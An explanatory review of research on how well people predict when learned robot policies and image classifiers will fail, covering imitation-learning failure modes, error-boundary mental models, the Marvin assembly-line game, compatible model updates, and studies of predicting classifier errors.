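# How well people predict when learned AI and robot policies will fail

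## What it means to predict a learned system's failure

Failure prediction means judging in advance whether a system will succeed or fail on a given case. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study it because people now supervise many machines whose behaviour nobody programmed line by line. A doctor reads a classifier's output, a driver sits in a car that steers itself, and a technician watches a robot arm and can stop it. The operator of a robot or vehicle is the person who supervises it and can take control. An operator who knows where the machine tends to go wrong can refuse the task, stay close to the controls or correct the movement early.

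A learned policy's failures are hard to predict largely because its behaviour comes from training rather than a written program. An engineer can read a conventional industrial robot's program to see what the robot will do when a part is missing. A learned policy, which maps what a robot or other agent observes to what it does next, consists of millions or billions of numbers that an engineer can't read as instructions.

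*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) describes how such a rule is learned. One person steered a low-cost robot arm through 225 demonstrations of a single task, picking up a green felt ball and dropping it in a basket while two red balls lay nearby as distractors. Two cameras and the arm's joint sensors recorded every demonstration at 30 frames a second. Training then adjusted the policy's numbers until, given the camera images and joint positions from a moment in a demonstration, it produced roughly the joint positions that the person had commanded next. In this method, called imitation learning, nobody programs in what a ball is or what the arm should do if the ball rolls away.

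### Why nobody can list the failures beforehand

Demonstrations capture the situations someone happened to record, along with the demonstrator's habits. In Cowling's study, the demonstrator usually paused before moving, for a median of 2.8 seconds. Diffusion Policy, one of the four kinds of policy in the study, learned to pause too, and its arm rarely started moving. After Cowling cut the pauses from the demonstrations and retrained the policy, the arm moved. Few people listing likely failures for a task with a ball and a basket would have included this one.

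Other gaps appear when the scene changes slightly. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten published policies that act on camera images and a written instruction, changing one aspect of the simulated tasks at a time. The policy π0 succeeded on 94% of the original tasks, 80% with altered lighting, 16% with the camera moved, and 7% with the arm starting in a different pose. Policies also differ in their weak spots. Altered lighting lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 72 percentage points but lowered that of its variant OpenVLA-OFT by only 11, a difference Fei and colleagues attribute largely to a second camera on the robot's wrist.

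Policies have improved since then, but unevenly. In *M-WAM*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raised the cameras in a simulator by 5 centimetres, and the success rates of four recent policies fell by 39 to 57 percentage points. Dimming the image to three tenths of its normal brightness lowered their success rates by only 7 to 12 points, though most onlookers would probably expect dimming to do more harm than moving the cameras. Wu and colleagues' own policy, which learns to predict how points in the scene move in three dimensions, lost less than 7 points under either change. So engineers can correct a weakness once they know about it. On a real two-armed robot, though, the same policy succeeded in 28 of 60 trials.

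Small errors also build on each other. A policy learns from the states the demonstrator visited. If it places the gripper a centimetre too far left, the next camera image is slightly unlike anything in the demonstrations. The next action is then a little worse, and the arm drifts further into unfamiliar states. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls the mismatch between the demonstrated states and those the policy reaches covariate shift, and its consequence compounding errors.

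The number of bad steps can grow roughly with the square of a run's length. Suppose a run has *T* steps, and each step has a small chance *ε* of a slip from which the policy never recovers. If a slip spoiled only its own step, the average run would contain *εT* bad steps. Because a slip also spoils every later step, the average is closer to *εT*²/2. With 500 steps and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a slip at each, that is about 12 bad steps per run instead of 0.05, and doubling the run's length raises the average to nearly 50. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), quadratic growth is the worst case for plain imitation when the choices are discrete. In continuous control, such as moving an arm, the growth can be exponential, and the same paper cites evidence that no change to the learning procedure alone can prevent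 it.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes one standard remedy for failures, in which engineers run the policy, ask an expert for the right action in the states it reached, add those answers to the training data and train again. Engineers identify the troublesome states by running the policy, so nobody has a list of them beforehand.

Finally, the same policy can act differently in what looks like the same situation. Many policies choose their actions partly at random. *Retriever* (2026) describes such a policy as a fixed function with an extra input, a string of random bits that the operator never sees. Success rates can vary even when the random seeds are fixed. *WorldToken* (2026) reports evaluating each of 50 policies three times on the same 1,150 episodes with the same seeds, and a single policy's success rate still varied by a median of 1.4 percentage points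 and a maximum of 4.1.

On a physical arm the variation is far larger. When Cowling tested one trained policy twice on the same ten ball placements, the two tests differed by an average of 2 successes. Two sets of ten fair coin tosses differ by about 1.8 heads on average. This variation limits how accurately anyone can predict failure, however much they study the policy. If a policy succeeds seven times in ten from a given starting position, and nothing visible distinguishes the successful runs from the failures, the best possible forecast of a single run is right seven times in ten.

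### Mental models and error boundaries

An operator predicts what a system will do from a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves, rather than from a list. People build this model from their experience with the system and their prior beliefs, and it can be wrong. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in a project's ignore list, and who may therefore send sensitive data to an outside company.

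*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 empirical studies and found the use of the concept of mental models "conceptually fragmented and methodologically diverse". Some researchers interview people, others ask them to draw the system or predict its output, and the results are hard to compare.

For failure prediction, the part of the mental model that counts is the part about errors. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, who went on to test in a game how people learn a machine's errors, supply the usual definition. Let *x* be an input and *h*(*x*) the system's output for it. The error boundary is a function

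*f* : (*x*, *h*(*x*)) → {T, F}

which gives "true" where the output is correct and "false" where it is not. It divides the cases that the system handles correctly from those it gets wrong. The person's mental model of that boundary is, in its simplest form, another function, *m* : *x*′ → {T, F}, where *x*′ stands for the features that the person can see. The little prime mark carries a good deal. A doctor may know that a patient skips medication, which is nowhere in the electronic record; the classifier may have fresh test results that the doctor has not read. Two cases that look identical to the person can differ for the machine, and its errors among them will then seem random.

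Where *m* and *f* disagree, the person either trusts an output that is wrong or overrides one that is right.

A system's decision boundary separates inputs that lead to one output from inputs that lead to another, whether or not those outputs are correct. A person who knows this boundary can predict what the system will do without judging whether it is correct. This is called action prediction.

An experiment from *LIBERO-Plus* illustrates how someone could predict what a robot will do without being able to predict whether it will fail. Fei and colleagues took tasks in which the robot had learned to pick up a can of alphabet soup, and changed the instruction to ask for the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero because the policies tended to keep fetching the soup. An onlooker who had watched many of these runs but couldn't hear the instruction would know where the gripper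 was going, but not whether the run would count as a success, because that depends on what the robot was asked to do.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that a model's error is a mismatch between its answer and the right answer, so recognising an error takes some knowledge of both. In a yes-or-no problem, once someone knows the model's answer, knowing whether it is wrong is equivalent to knowing the right answer. They therefore argue that an explanation of how a model reaches its outputs can help people guess those outputs, but cannot help them spot errors unless they bring some knowledge of the task themselves. Many experiments test whether people can guess a model's output, which does not show whether they could tell when it is wrong.

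Robot operators can recognize a failure more easily than doctors can, because they usually know what the task is and can see when the robot drops a can. But they often don't know whether a particular grip, at a particular angle, will hold.

### Before the task, during the run and at takeover

An operator may have to forecast at three different moments, with different evidence each time.

Before a robot starts a task, its operator has to predict whether it will succeed. The operator has the instruction, a view of the scene and perhaps a record of past attempts, usually given as a task success rate, the share of attempts that the robot completes. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) uses a questionnaire to study this kind of prediction. Participants read that a robot is to move a Coke can to a basket and that it estimates its chance of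 success at 60%, and then rate statements such as "I will be surprised if the robot fails." The robots run on a robot foundation model, a large learned policy meant to carry out many tasks, including some it has never been tested on. Those tasks have no success rate, so the operator has to reason from similar ones.

During the run, the operator has to predict whether the robot is about to fail. They can now watch the movement itself, but have only seconds to judge it. Cowling sorted every run by whether the arm started, reached the ball, carried it and delivered it. In 47% of the runs with one policy, SmolVLA, the arm never started. An operator who knows this will take ten motionless seconds as a sign of failure, while one who doesn't might wait, thinking the arm is just slow to start. The forecast matters most under human-gated intervention, where the operator rather than the machine decides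 when to take over, because nobody steps in if the operator doesn't see the failure coming.

When a person takes control from the automation, called takeover, they need to know what the machine is doing and why. This is mainly action prediction. Suppose the operator grabs the controls as the arm heads for the soup. If the operator knows that the policy goes for the soup whatever the instruction, the correction is obvious. An operator who thinks the arm is avoiding an obstacle may look for the obstacle first, or steer back onto the same wrong path.

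Human-factors researchers use the term automation surprise when automation does something the operator did not expect. Often the operator notices only after the effect appears, such as when a robot has already dropped a can. A silent failure, which the automation neither detects nor announces, makes this more likely because no alarm warns an operator who did not foresee the failure during the run. Operators can also be surprised when they take over, if they have seen that something is wrong but cannot explain it and so do not know what to undo. A mistaken forecast before the task does less harm by itself, because an operator who expected success but is watching closely can still see the robot's grip begin to slip.

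### How to score a forecast

Accuracy, the share of forecasts that turn out right, is a misleading measure of failure prediction because most systems that people use succeed most of the time. If 80 of 100 robot runs succeed, a person who predicts success every time, without looking at the runs, is right 80 times. A forecaster with real skill at predicting failure has to beat this base-rate guess, which always gives the most common outcome.

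Suppose next that an operator watches the runs and flags 25 of them as failures, and that 12 of the 25 do fail. The other 13 flags are false alarms. Of the 75 runs the operator lets pass, 67 succeed and 8 fail. The operator therefore makes 79 correct forecasts (12 plus 67), one fewer than the person who guessed from the base rate without watching. But the operator catches 12 of the 20 failures, while that person catches none. Someone who flagged 25 runs at random would catch 5 on average.

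| Forecaster | Correct, of 100 | Failures caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "success" | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Operator who flags 25 runs | 79 | 12 | 13 |
| Flags 25 runs by lot (average) | 65 | 5 | 20 |

The operator can clearly predict failures to some extent, which accuracy alone doesn't show. Whether this ability is useful depends on how much worse a failure is than a needless interruption. Compared with never stepping in, acting on the operator's flags prevents at most 12 failures and causes 13 needless interruptions. That is worthwhile if a failure breaks the robot, but not if it only means picking up a felt ball.

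Another measure is calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. If the operator was 90% sure of each of the 25 flags, they were heavily overconfident, because only 12 of the flagged runs (48%) failed. Good calibration is not enough either, because a person who gives every run an 80% chance of success is perfectly calibrated over these 100 runs but cannot tell the bad runs from the good ones.

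The score for a forecast made during a run should also state when the forecast was made. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tests a learned predictor that does the operator's job. It counts the failures the predictor catches when 25%, 50% and 75% of the run has passed, while holding false alarms at 10% of the successful runs. At the 75% mark, the repaired predictor caught 70% of failures, up from 53% before the repair, though on runs that were also in its training data. Applied to the 100 runs above, those rates would mean 14 failures caught and 8 false alarms, or 86 correct forecasts. The operator would have only the last quarter of each run to act.

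## A game in which people learn a machine's error rule

Nobody fully knows a real robot's error boundary, so an experimenter can't easily check how much of it an operator has learned. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a machine and defining its error boundary themselves. They could then compare each choice a person made with the choice someone who knew the boundary perfectly would have made.

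The online game is set on an assembly line. Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes come down the line, and the player must label each one as defective or not. An assistant called Marvin recommends a label. The player either accepts it or presses a "compute" button, which always produces the right label. The player then sees the result and the payment, and the next object appears.

The software decided at random which objects were defective, so players could not learn to spot them. Marvin's mistakes, however, followed a hidden rule based on features the player could see. For example, Marvin might be wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. Players could earn a high score only by learning this error boundary, so that they knew when to ignore Marvin.

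Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers to play each version of the game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay. The workers earned about $20 an hour on average.

### When accepting pays

A worker gained 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. Pressing "compute" earned nothing and cost nothing, except the chance of a reward. If *p* is the probability that Marvin is right about an object, accepting earns on average

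4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents.

This is above zero only when *p* is more than 0.8, so a worker should accept only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right. Bansal and colleagues chose the lopsided payments to imitate decisions in which the harm from a mistake far outweighs the benefit of a success.

Because of this threshold, a worker may be right to press "compute" even when they expect Marvin to succeed. For example, a worker who thinks Marvin is 70% likely to be right should still press "compute", because accepting would lose 2 cents on average. The game therefore measures whether people act well on their forecasts, and the forecasts themselves only indirectly.

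Workers improved with practice. Bansal and colleagues compared the average worker's earnings in each round with what a player who knew the rule would have earned, and the gap shrank as the game went on. Early on, the gap was widest in rounds where Marvin was wrong, because workers who didn't yet know the rule accepted the advice and paid the penalty.

### One worker's path to the rule

Bansal and colleagues followed one worker's choices in detail. In this version of the game, the worker could see three features of each object, and Marvin was wrong about every small circle, whatever its colour.

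The worker first accepted bad advice about a small red circle and lost 16 cents. They then started overriding Marvin on small red circles, which was correct but too narrow. They kept accepting bad advice about small blue circles until they learned to override on those too. Then they accepted bad advice about a small red circle again and lost another 16 cents. After this mistake, the worker apparently combined the two lessons and saw that colour didn't matter. From then on they made the best choice every time. Most of their wrong decisions came before round 45.

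Bansal and colleagues call a working rule over-fitted if it misses some of the machine's errors and over-generalised if it covers too much. A worker who distrusted all small shapes would have over-generalised. Each error that an over-fitted rule misses costs 16 cents, while each needless override gives up only 4 cents. A cautious player would therefore do better to start with a broad suspicion and narrow it, but this worker started with a narrow one and broadened it.

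The worker's reasoning is inferred from their clicks, and one case can't show how most people learn. But it does show that someone can respond correctly to a series of failures before understanding what the failures have in common. An observer who tested this worker early in the game, and only on small red circles, would have thought the worker had found the rule.

### Simple rules and extra features

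Bansal and colleagues varied three properties that might make an error boundary harder to learn. The first, parsimony, is the simplicity of the rule. They wrote each rule as one or more combinations of features, such as "red and square". Each feature in a combination is a literal, and a combination of literals joined by "and" is a conjunction. A medical classifier might have the more complicated rule

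(old ∧ high blood pressure) ∨ (young ∧ low blood pressure),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". This has two conjunctions of two literals each. Workers earned less when Marvin's rule had this form than when it had a single conjunction. Some features may catch the eye more than others, so different workers received rules of the same form with different features. One might have "red and square" and another "blue and circle".

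Scores also generally fell as the number of features that a player could see, which Bansal and colleagues call task dimensionality, rose. This may be because more features allow more possible rules. If each feature has two possible values, three features allow 12 different rules with two literals, five allow 40, and ten allow 180. Joining two of the 12 three-feature rules with an "or" gives 66 possible pairs, which helps to explain why an "or" makes the search so much longer.

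With the number of visible features held constant, scores rose as a single conjunction gained literals, even though a longer rule is less parsimonious. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific, since "small red circles" covers fewer kinds of object than "small circles". But elsewhere they report that people form a mental model more easily when the rule has fewer literals. Both could be true if a narrower rule also made errors rarer, because a worker who never discovered the rule would then lose less money. The total score doesn't show whether workers learned the rule better or were just penalized less.

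### Noise on one side of the rule and on both

The third property, stochasticity, is how far the errors depart from the rule. So far Marvin had been wrong on every object that fitted the rule and on no others. Errors in real systems seldom match a rule so exactly. A learned classifier may smooth over unusual cases to keep its model simple, the person may not see all the features it uses, and some outcomes are partly random.

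Bansal and colleagues described each version of the game by two numbers: Marvin's chance of being wrong about an object outside the rule, and its chance of being wrong about one inside the rule. They compared the tidy version, (0, 1), with (0, 0.85), (0, 0.7) and (0.15, 0.85). The payments determine the average value of accepting Marvin's advice in each version.

| Chance of error (outside, inside) | Accepting outside the rule | Accepting inside the rule | Share of workers making the best choice |
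|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | +4 cents | −16 cents | Rose with practice |
| (0, 0.85) | +4 cents | −13 cents | Rose with practice |
| (0, 0.7) | +4 cents | −10 cents | Rose with practice |
| (0.15, 0.85) | +1 cent | −13 cents | Stayed near 50% |

In all four versions, the best policy is to accept outside the rule and override inside it. When errors occurred only inside the rule, workers moved towards this policy, and the share choosing correctly eventually reached 100%. When errors occurred on both sides, workers barely improved.

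The last version is harder partly because the errors are worse clues. Suppose that 20 of every 100 objects fit the rule. In the (0, 0.85) version, Marvin makes 17 errors on average, all on objects that fit the rule, so any object Marvin gets wrong must fit it. In the (0.15, 0.85) version, Marvin also makes an average of 12 errors on the other 80 objects. About four in ten errors are then on objects that don't fit the rule, so a worker who looks for what all the errors have in common will fail.

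The last version also pays much less for knowing the rule. Outside it, Marvin is right 85% of the time, only just above the break-even point, and accepting earns

0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 3.4 − 2.4 = 1 cent

on average, against 4 cents without noise. Over the same 100 objects, a worker who knew the rule would earn 80 cents instead of 320. That cent is also hard to notice, because it is the average of many gains of 4 cents and occasional losses of 16. A worker would have to accept about 200 times outside the rule before the average gain stood clear of chance, by the usual standard of two standard errors.

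The 50% figure therefore doesn't prove that people had learned nothing. A worker might know the rule perfectly and still press "compute" every time, because an average gain of 1 cent hardly seems worth a 15% chance of losing 16 cents. Most of those choices would count as wrong in the game. But someone who knew the rule could still use it to predict Marvin's success or failure correctly 85% of the time, compared with 71% for always guessing that Marvin is right.

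Workers were also wary in the (0, 0.7) version. Marvin was right in more rounds, but fewer than half of the workers accepted its advice in those rounds. Bansal and colleagues take this as a sign that noise makes it hard to trust Marvin. But in some of those rounds, Marvin may have happened to be right about an object that fitted the rule. A worker who knew the rule would have overridden Marvin there too.

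Other research has found a clearer tendency to underuse good advice. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people tried to detect a signal with and without a diagnostic aid. Even with the aid, they consistently performed worse than the best strategy would have, and they used the aid less efficiently as it became more useful.

### What the game leaves out

Marvin's rules were artificial and used the same few features that the worker could see on the screen. A robot operator isn't given a list of features that might matter. For example, policies failed when Wu and colleagues raised the cameras by 5 centimetres, and an operator might not think to consider camera height. The game tests whether people can find the right combination of features once they know the candidates, which is probably the easier part of the problem.

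Workers also found out within seconds whether Marvin was right, while a doctor who uses a classifier to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days may wait a month. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a worker sees about 30 errors in 150 rounds. If it were right 99% of the time, they would see one or two, too few to reveal even a simple rule. So it may be harder to learn when more reliable systems will fail, at least from experience alone.

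The published results also leave out the worst-scoring quarter of workers in each version, so about 19 of the 25 remained. Bansal and colleagues did this to exclude people who clicked carelessly to collect the fee, a real problem on Mechanical Turk. But a worker who tried hard and never found the rule can score just as low. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, always accepting, always pressing "compute" and choosing at random all earn zero on average, and so does an honest worker who has learned nothing. Removing low scorers therefore makes learning look faster and more common than it was.

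The comparisons between versions are more trustworthy, because the same cut removed the poorest performers from all of them. The cut alone is unlikely to explain why workers improved with one-sided noise but not with noise on both sides. The claim that everyone eventually made the best choice is weaker, because it leaves out the workers who were removed.

Bansal and colleagues advise developers to prefer models with simple and regular errors, even if those models are slightly less accurate. The game supports the idea that such errors are easier to learn. But Bansal and colleagues also warn that simplifying an error boundary might make it noisier. With a real classifier, a developer would also first have to find the error boundary.

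### When an update moves the errors

A person's knowledge of a machine's errors can become outdated as soon as the developer replaces the machine. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose classifier is 95% accurate. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, so the doctor now accepts wrong advice about them. The same thing can happen when a carmaker updates the driver-assistance software in cars already on the road.

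In a test of this, workers played 150 rounds of the assembly-line game, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% after the first 75. For one group, the error rule stayed the same. For a second, it narrowed, for example from "blue squares" to "small blue squares", so Marvin made no new kinds of error. For a third, the new rule included objects that Marvin had previously got right.

The narrower rule improved the team's performance. The third group had to learn the boundary again, so it did worse than workers whose Marvin had received no update.

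The extra accuracy was worth little by comparison. A worker who knew the rule perfectly would earn an average of 3.2 cents a round with the old Marvin (4 cents on 80% of objects) and 3.4 cents with the new one, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds. Accepting a single wrong recommendation costs 16 cents, so a worker who trusted Marvin even once on an object that had become unsafe lost the whole benefit of the update. With milder penalties or a longer game, workers might have earned more with the more accurate version.

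Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if the new version is right wherever the old one was. They measure partial compatibility with a score,

*C* = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right).

Accuracy alone does not determine *C*. If the old version is right on 80 cases in 100 and the new one on 85, *C* can be anywhere from 0.81 to 1. At 0.81, the new version corrects all 20 of the old errors but makes 15 new ones, all on cases where the user had reason to trust the machine.

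To test how compatible ordinary updates are, Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then trained replacements on 5,000. The classifiers predicted whether a convict would reoffend, a borrower would fail to repay or a patient would die in hospital. Compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest came from logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the hospital data. Its replacement was better at ranking patients by risk but was wrong on 60% of the cases that the first version had got right. A model that ranks patients better can still give worse yes-or-no answers, depending on the risk level it uses as a cutoff. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), the full version of the study, concludes that current learning algorithms do not produce compatible updates.

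Their remedy is to change what the new classifier learns to minimise. Ordinary training reduces a loss, *L*, which grows as the classifier gives less probability to the right answers. They add a second term:

*L*<sub>c</sub> = *L* + *λD*.

Here *D* is the same loss counted only over examples that the old version got right, so new errors are penalized more than old ones. The developer chooses the weight *λ*. Raising it from zero at first improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy more. These tests measured classifiers on stored data. They did not measure whether people make better decisions with a classifier retrained in this way, though the game gives some reason to expect it.

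### How many errors, and where

Marvin's workers had to learn where the errors occurred as well as how many there were. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. They varied how many attempts failed (one, three or five) and whether the failures were on the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The experimenters drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, it makes sense for people to bid what they think the chance is worth.

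Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy tasks to discourage people more.

People may still have noticed the pattern. Someone who realised that the tool failed on simple diagrams might bid little for those and a lot for complex ones, while someone who had seen the opposite pattern might do the reverse, and their average bids could be identical. Anthis and colleagues suggest that future experiments should also vary how easily people can learn the error pattern, as the game with Marvin did for a much simpler kind of advice.

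The bids also fell proportionally less than the tool's success rate, which dropped from 90% to 50% between the best and worst conditions. A proportional drop would have taken bids from 27 cents to 15, but people still bid 21. Estimates can move in the right direction and still be far off, so researchers distinguish sensitivity (whether people's estimates follow changes in a machine's reliability) from calibration (here, whether the estimates match the true figure). *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines both, varying how much experience people have with a decision aid and how noticeable its errors are. The amount of experience matters even for an ideal observer, because after 20 rounds with an aid that is right 80% of the time, the observed success rate will typically be off by about 9 percentage points.

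Some caution about a short record is therefore reasonable. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Their estimates of its accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they would have if people had used Bayes' rule to combine their earlier beliefs with the new evidence.

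An error of that size could change the decision with Marvin's payments. Suppose a worker starts out believing Marvin is 90% reliable, as firmly as if they had seen 9 successes in 10 rounds. Marvin then gets 6 of the next 10 right. By Bayes' rule, the worker's estimate should fall to 15 out of 20, or 75%, and they should start overriding. A worker who lowers the estimate only half as far will stop at 82.5%, just above the break-even point, and keep accepting.

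Participants also carried their estimates from one task to the next, although the system's accuracy differed between tasks. A person whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

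## Guessing which photographs a classifier will get wrong

Unlike Marvin, a trained image classifier has no error rule that an experimenter can look up. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could predict such a classifier's answers anyway. The classifier, at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, decided whether a photograph was about baseball.

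### Sixty photographs and a baseball classifier

The classifier had two parts. A neural network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, turned each picture into a list of 4,096 numbers, called its features. A second program used the features to answer yes or no. This program had learned from 9,023 pictures, about half showing baseball and most of the rest showing other sports, and it was right more than 90% of the time.

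Glasgow and colleagues recruited 149 people through Mechanical Turk and showed each of them 60 photographs in three blocks of 20. For every photograph, participants said whether they thought it was about baseball, predicted the classifier's answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the classifier's answer. Everyone earned $15, and the best 35% in the final block earned $5 more.

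Each block had ten baseball pictures and ten others. The researchers chose them so that the classifier got 14 right and six wrong, rejecting three baseball pictures and accepting three of the others. It therefore failed more often than it normally would.

The control group saw only the photograph. In the second and third blocks, the other group also saw the photograph's four nearest neighbours, the pictures with the most similar features. If the neighbours of a lacrosse photograph are all baseball pictures, the classifier may well mistake it for baseball too. To find the neighbours, Glasgow and colleagues used a method called t-SNE to reduce each picture's 4,096 numbers to two, which they treated as its position on a flat map, and then took the four closest pictures.

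| Average correct predictions, of 20 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Neighbour group | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Always predicting that the classifier is right | 14 | 14 | 14 |

### Whether the neighbours helped

The neighbour group beat the controls by half a picture in the second block and by 1.5 pictures in the third. The gap in the third block is very unlikely to be due to chance. Glasgow and colleagues conclude that seeing the neighbours improved people's predictions.

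But someone who trusted the classifier every time would score 14. The controls, who saw no neighbours, never reached that, and the neighbour group passed it only in the last block, by 0.3 of a picture. The reported test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.2 for the neighbour group's average, so that lead could easily be luck. Seeing the neighbours helped people predict better than the controls did, but not clearly better than they would have by always trusting the classifier.

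The scores also give a little information about how people went wrong. A participant who knows what is in each picture would score 14 by predicting no errors. Each error they foresee adds a point, and each false alarm subtracts one. The controls averaged 12.8 in the last block, so their false alarms outnumbered the errors they caught by an average of 1.2. This average can't distinguish random guessing from slight skill. Someone who flagged three pictures at random would average 12.8, and so would someone who flagged eight and caught three or four of the six errors, when luck alone would catch 2.4.

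Practice alone also showed little clear benefit. The controls' scores rose by 1.4 pictures between the first and second blocks, then fell by 0.6. The order of the last two blocks varied between participants, so harder pictures can't explain the drop. But the first block always came first, and its pictures may have been the hardest, which could explain the earlier gain.

The neighbours helped participants most when all or most of the four belonged to the class that the classifier was about to choose. When few did, the group shown neighbours did worse than the controls. Such cases were fairly common because the researchers had deliberately picked many targets with neighbours from the other class. The map may have added to the problem, since reducing 4,096 numbers to two distorts distances. Two pictures could be close together on the map without being very similar in the 4,096 numbers that the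 classifier used.

Seeing the neighbours also changed what people thought the photographs showed. In the first block, the neighbour group labelled 98.9% of the photographs correctly. Once the neighbours appeared, this fell to 92.4% and then 93.4%, while the controls stayed at about 98%. On one photograph, 56% of the neighbour group gave the right label, compared with 99% of the controls. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had become "mechanomorphized", judging the photographs more as the machine did.

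This side effect casts some doubt on the improvement, because people can predict a classifier's answer without recognising that it is wrong. Suppose a participant sees baseball neighbours under a football picture, decides that the picture shows baseball and predicts that the classifier will agree. If it does, the prediction counts as correct, even though the participant hasn't noticed the classifier's mistake. In the last block, participants in the neighbour group mislabelled about 1.3 pictures each, and their advantage over the controls was 1.5. If the classifier got many of the same pictures wrong, much of that advantage was action prediction and would not have helped anyone catch a failure.

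One of the weaker participants wrote that the only thing to change during the experiment "was my confusion". A stronger participant at first expected bats and gloves to matter, but came to think that the field and the players' uniforms mattered more.

### Crediting the machine with one's own eyesight

An earlier study from the same laboratory, *Mental models of AI-based systems* (Bos, Glasgow and colleagues, 2019), also asked people to predict an image classifier's results. According to Glasgow and colleagues, participants did not improve over several trials and tended to assume that the classifier saw images the way they did.

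Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, explains why it is often a mistake to assume that a classifier sees as people do. People recognise a dog from its shadow, from a line drawing or when a fence hides half of it, but changes like these could cause errors in the classifiers of the time. Many of those classifiers had also learned a fixed list of 1,000 categories, with more than 100 breeds of dog but no plain "dog". Such a classifier would label an unfamiliar dog as something like "Chesapeake Bay Retriever", and a person might take this for expertise. Still, Bos and colleagues thought that assuming the machine sees as we do could be a reasonable way to start building a mental model before any evidence is available.

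In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) measured how far people project their own beliefs onto an image classifier. They asked people which of two labels ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, would give each photograph. For a photograph of a barn with a weathervane, the options were "barn" and "flagpole", and ResNet-50 had chosen "flagpole". Participants got no feedback, and the classifier was wrong on two-thirds of the photographs, far more than in normal use.

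The 76 participants who saw no explanations predicted 85% of the classifier's correct answers and 33% of its errors, while random guessing would have got half of each. This is fairly close to the result for someone who knew every right answer and assumed the classifier did too, who would predict all of its correct answers and none of its errors. The better people could tell two categories apart, the better they predicted the classifier's correct answers and the worse they predicted its errors.

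Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that people project their own beliefs onto the machine. A simpler explanation may be that people assume computers are usually right. Someone who assumed this would also answer "barn" and do worse on errors in familiar categories, because they know the right answer there. The two explanations differ in what they imply only for pictures that people themselves find difficult or strange, where someone who projects has reason to expect errors and someone who merely trusts the machine does not.

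People do project in other settings. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment (2025)*, participants predicted what a generative AI system would choose, and relied on their own choices about as much as when they predicted other people's. Their predictions about other people were considerably more accurate, so projection seems to work better when the other party really is similar.

### Pictures that look difficult

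There is good evidence that people's own sense of difficulty can help them predict a classifier's errors. *When will AI misclassify?* (2023) used natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs that many different classifiers misclassify. For instance, a classifier may label a bird casting a shadow as a sundial, or a straw beach umbrella as a broom. In the first of five experiments, people with no special training accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify. In later experiments, people could also predict what the wrong label would be, even when the photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream.

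*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) also used such photographs, and its results seem at first to conflict with this. Its 160 participants chose between the true label and the one ResNet-50 had given. Without explanations, a typical participant predicted only about 26% of the errors on natural adversarial photographs, and about the same share on ordinary ones.

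I think both results can be right, because people may be able to rank pictures by difficulty while still expecting too few errors. A person can pick the odd-looking photograph as the one more likely to fool a machine. If asked what the machine will call it, the same person may still give the true label, because that seems more likely than any particular mistake. The contrast between the pictures also matters, since photographs that fool nearly every classifier stand out more than the borderline cases on which a single classifier will fail.

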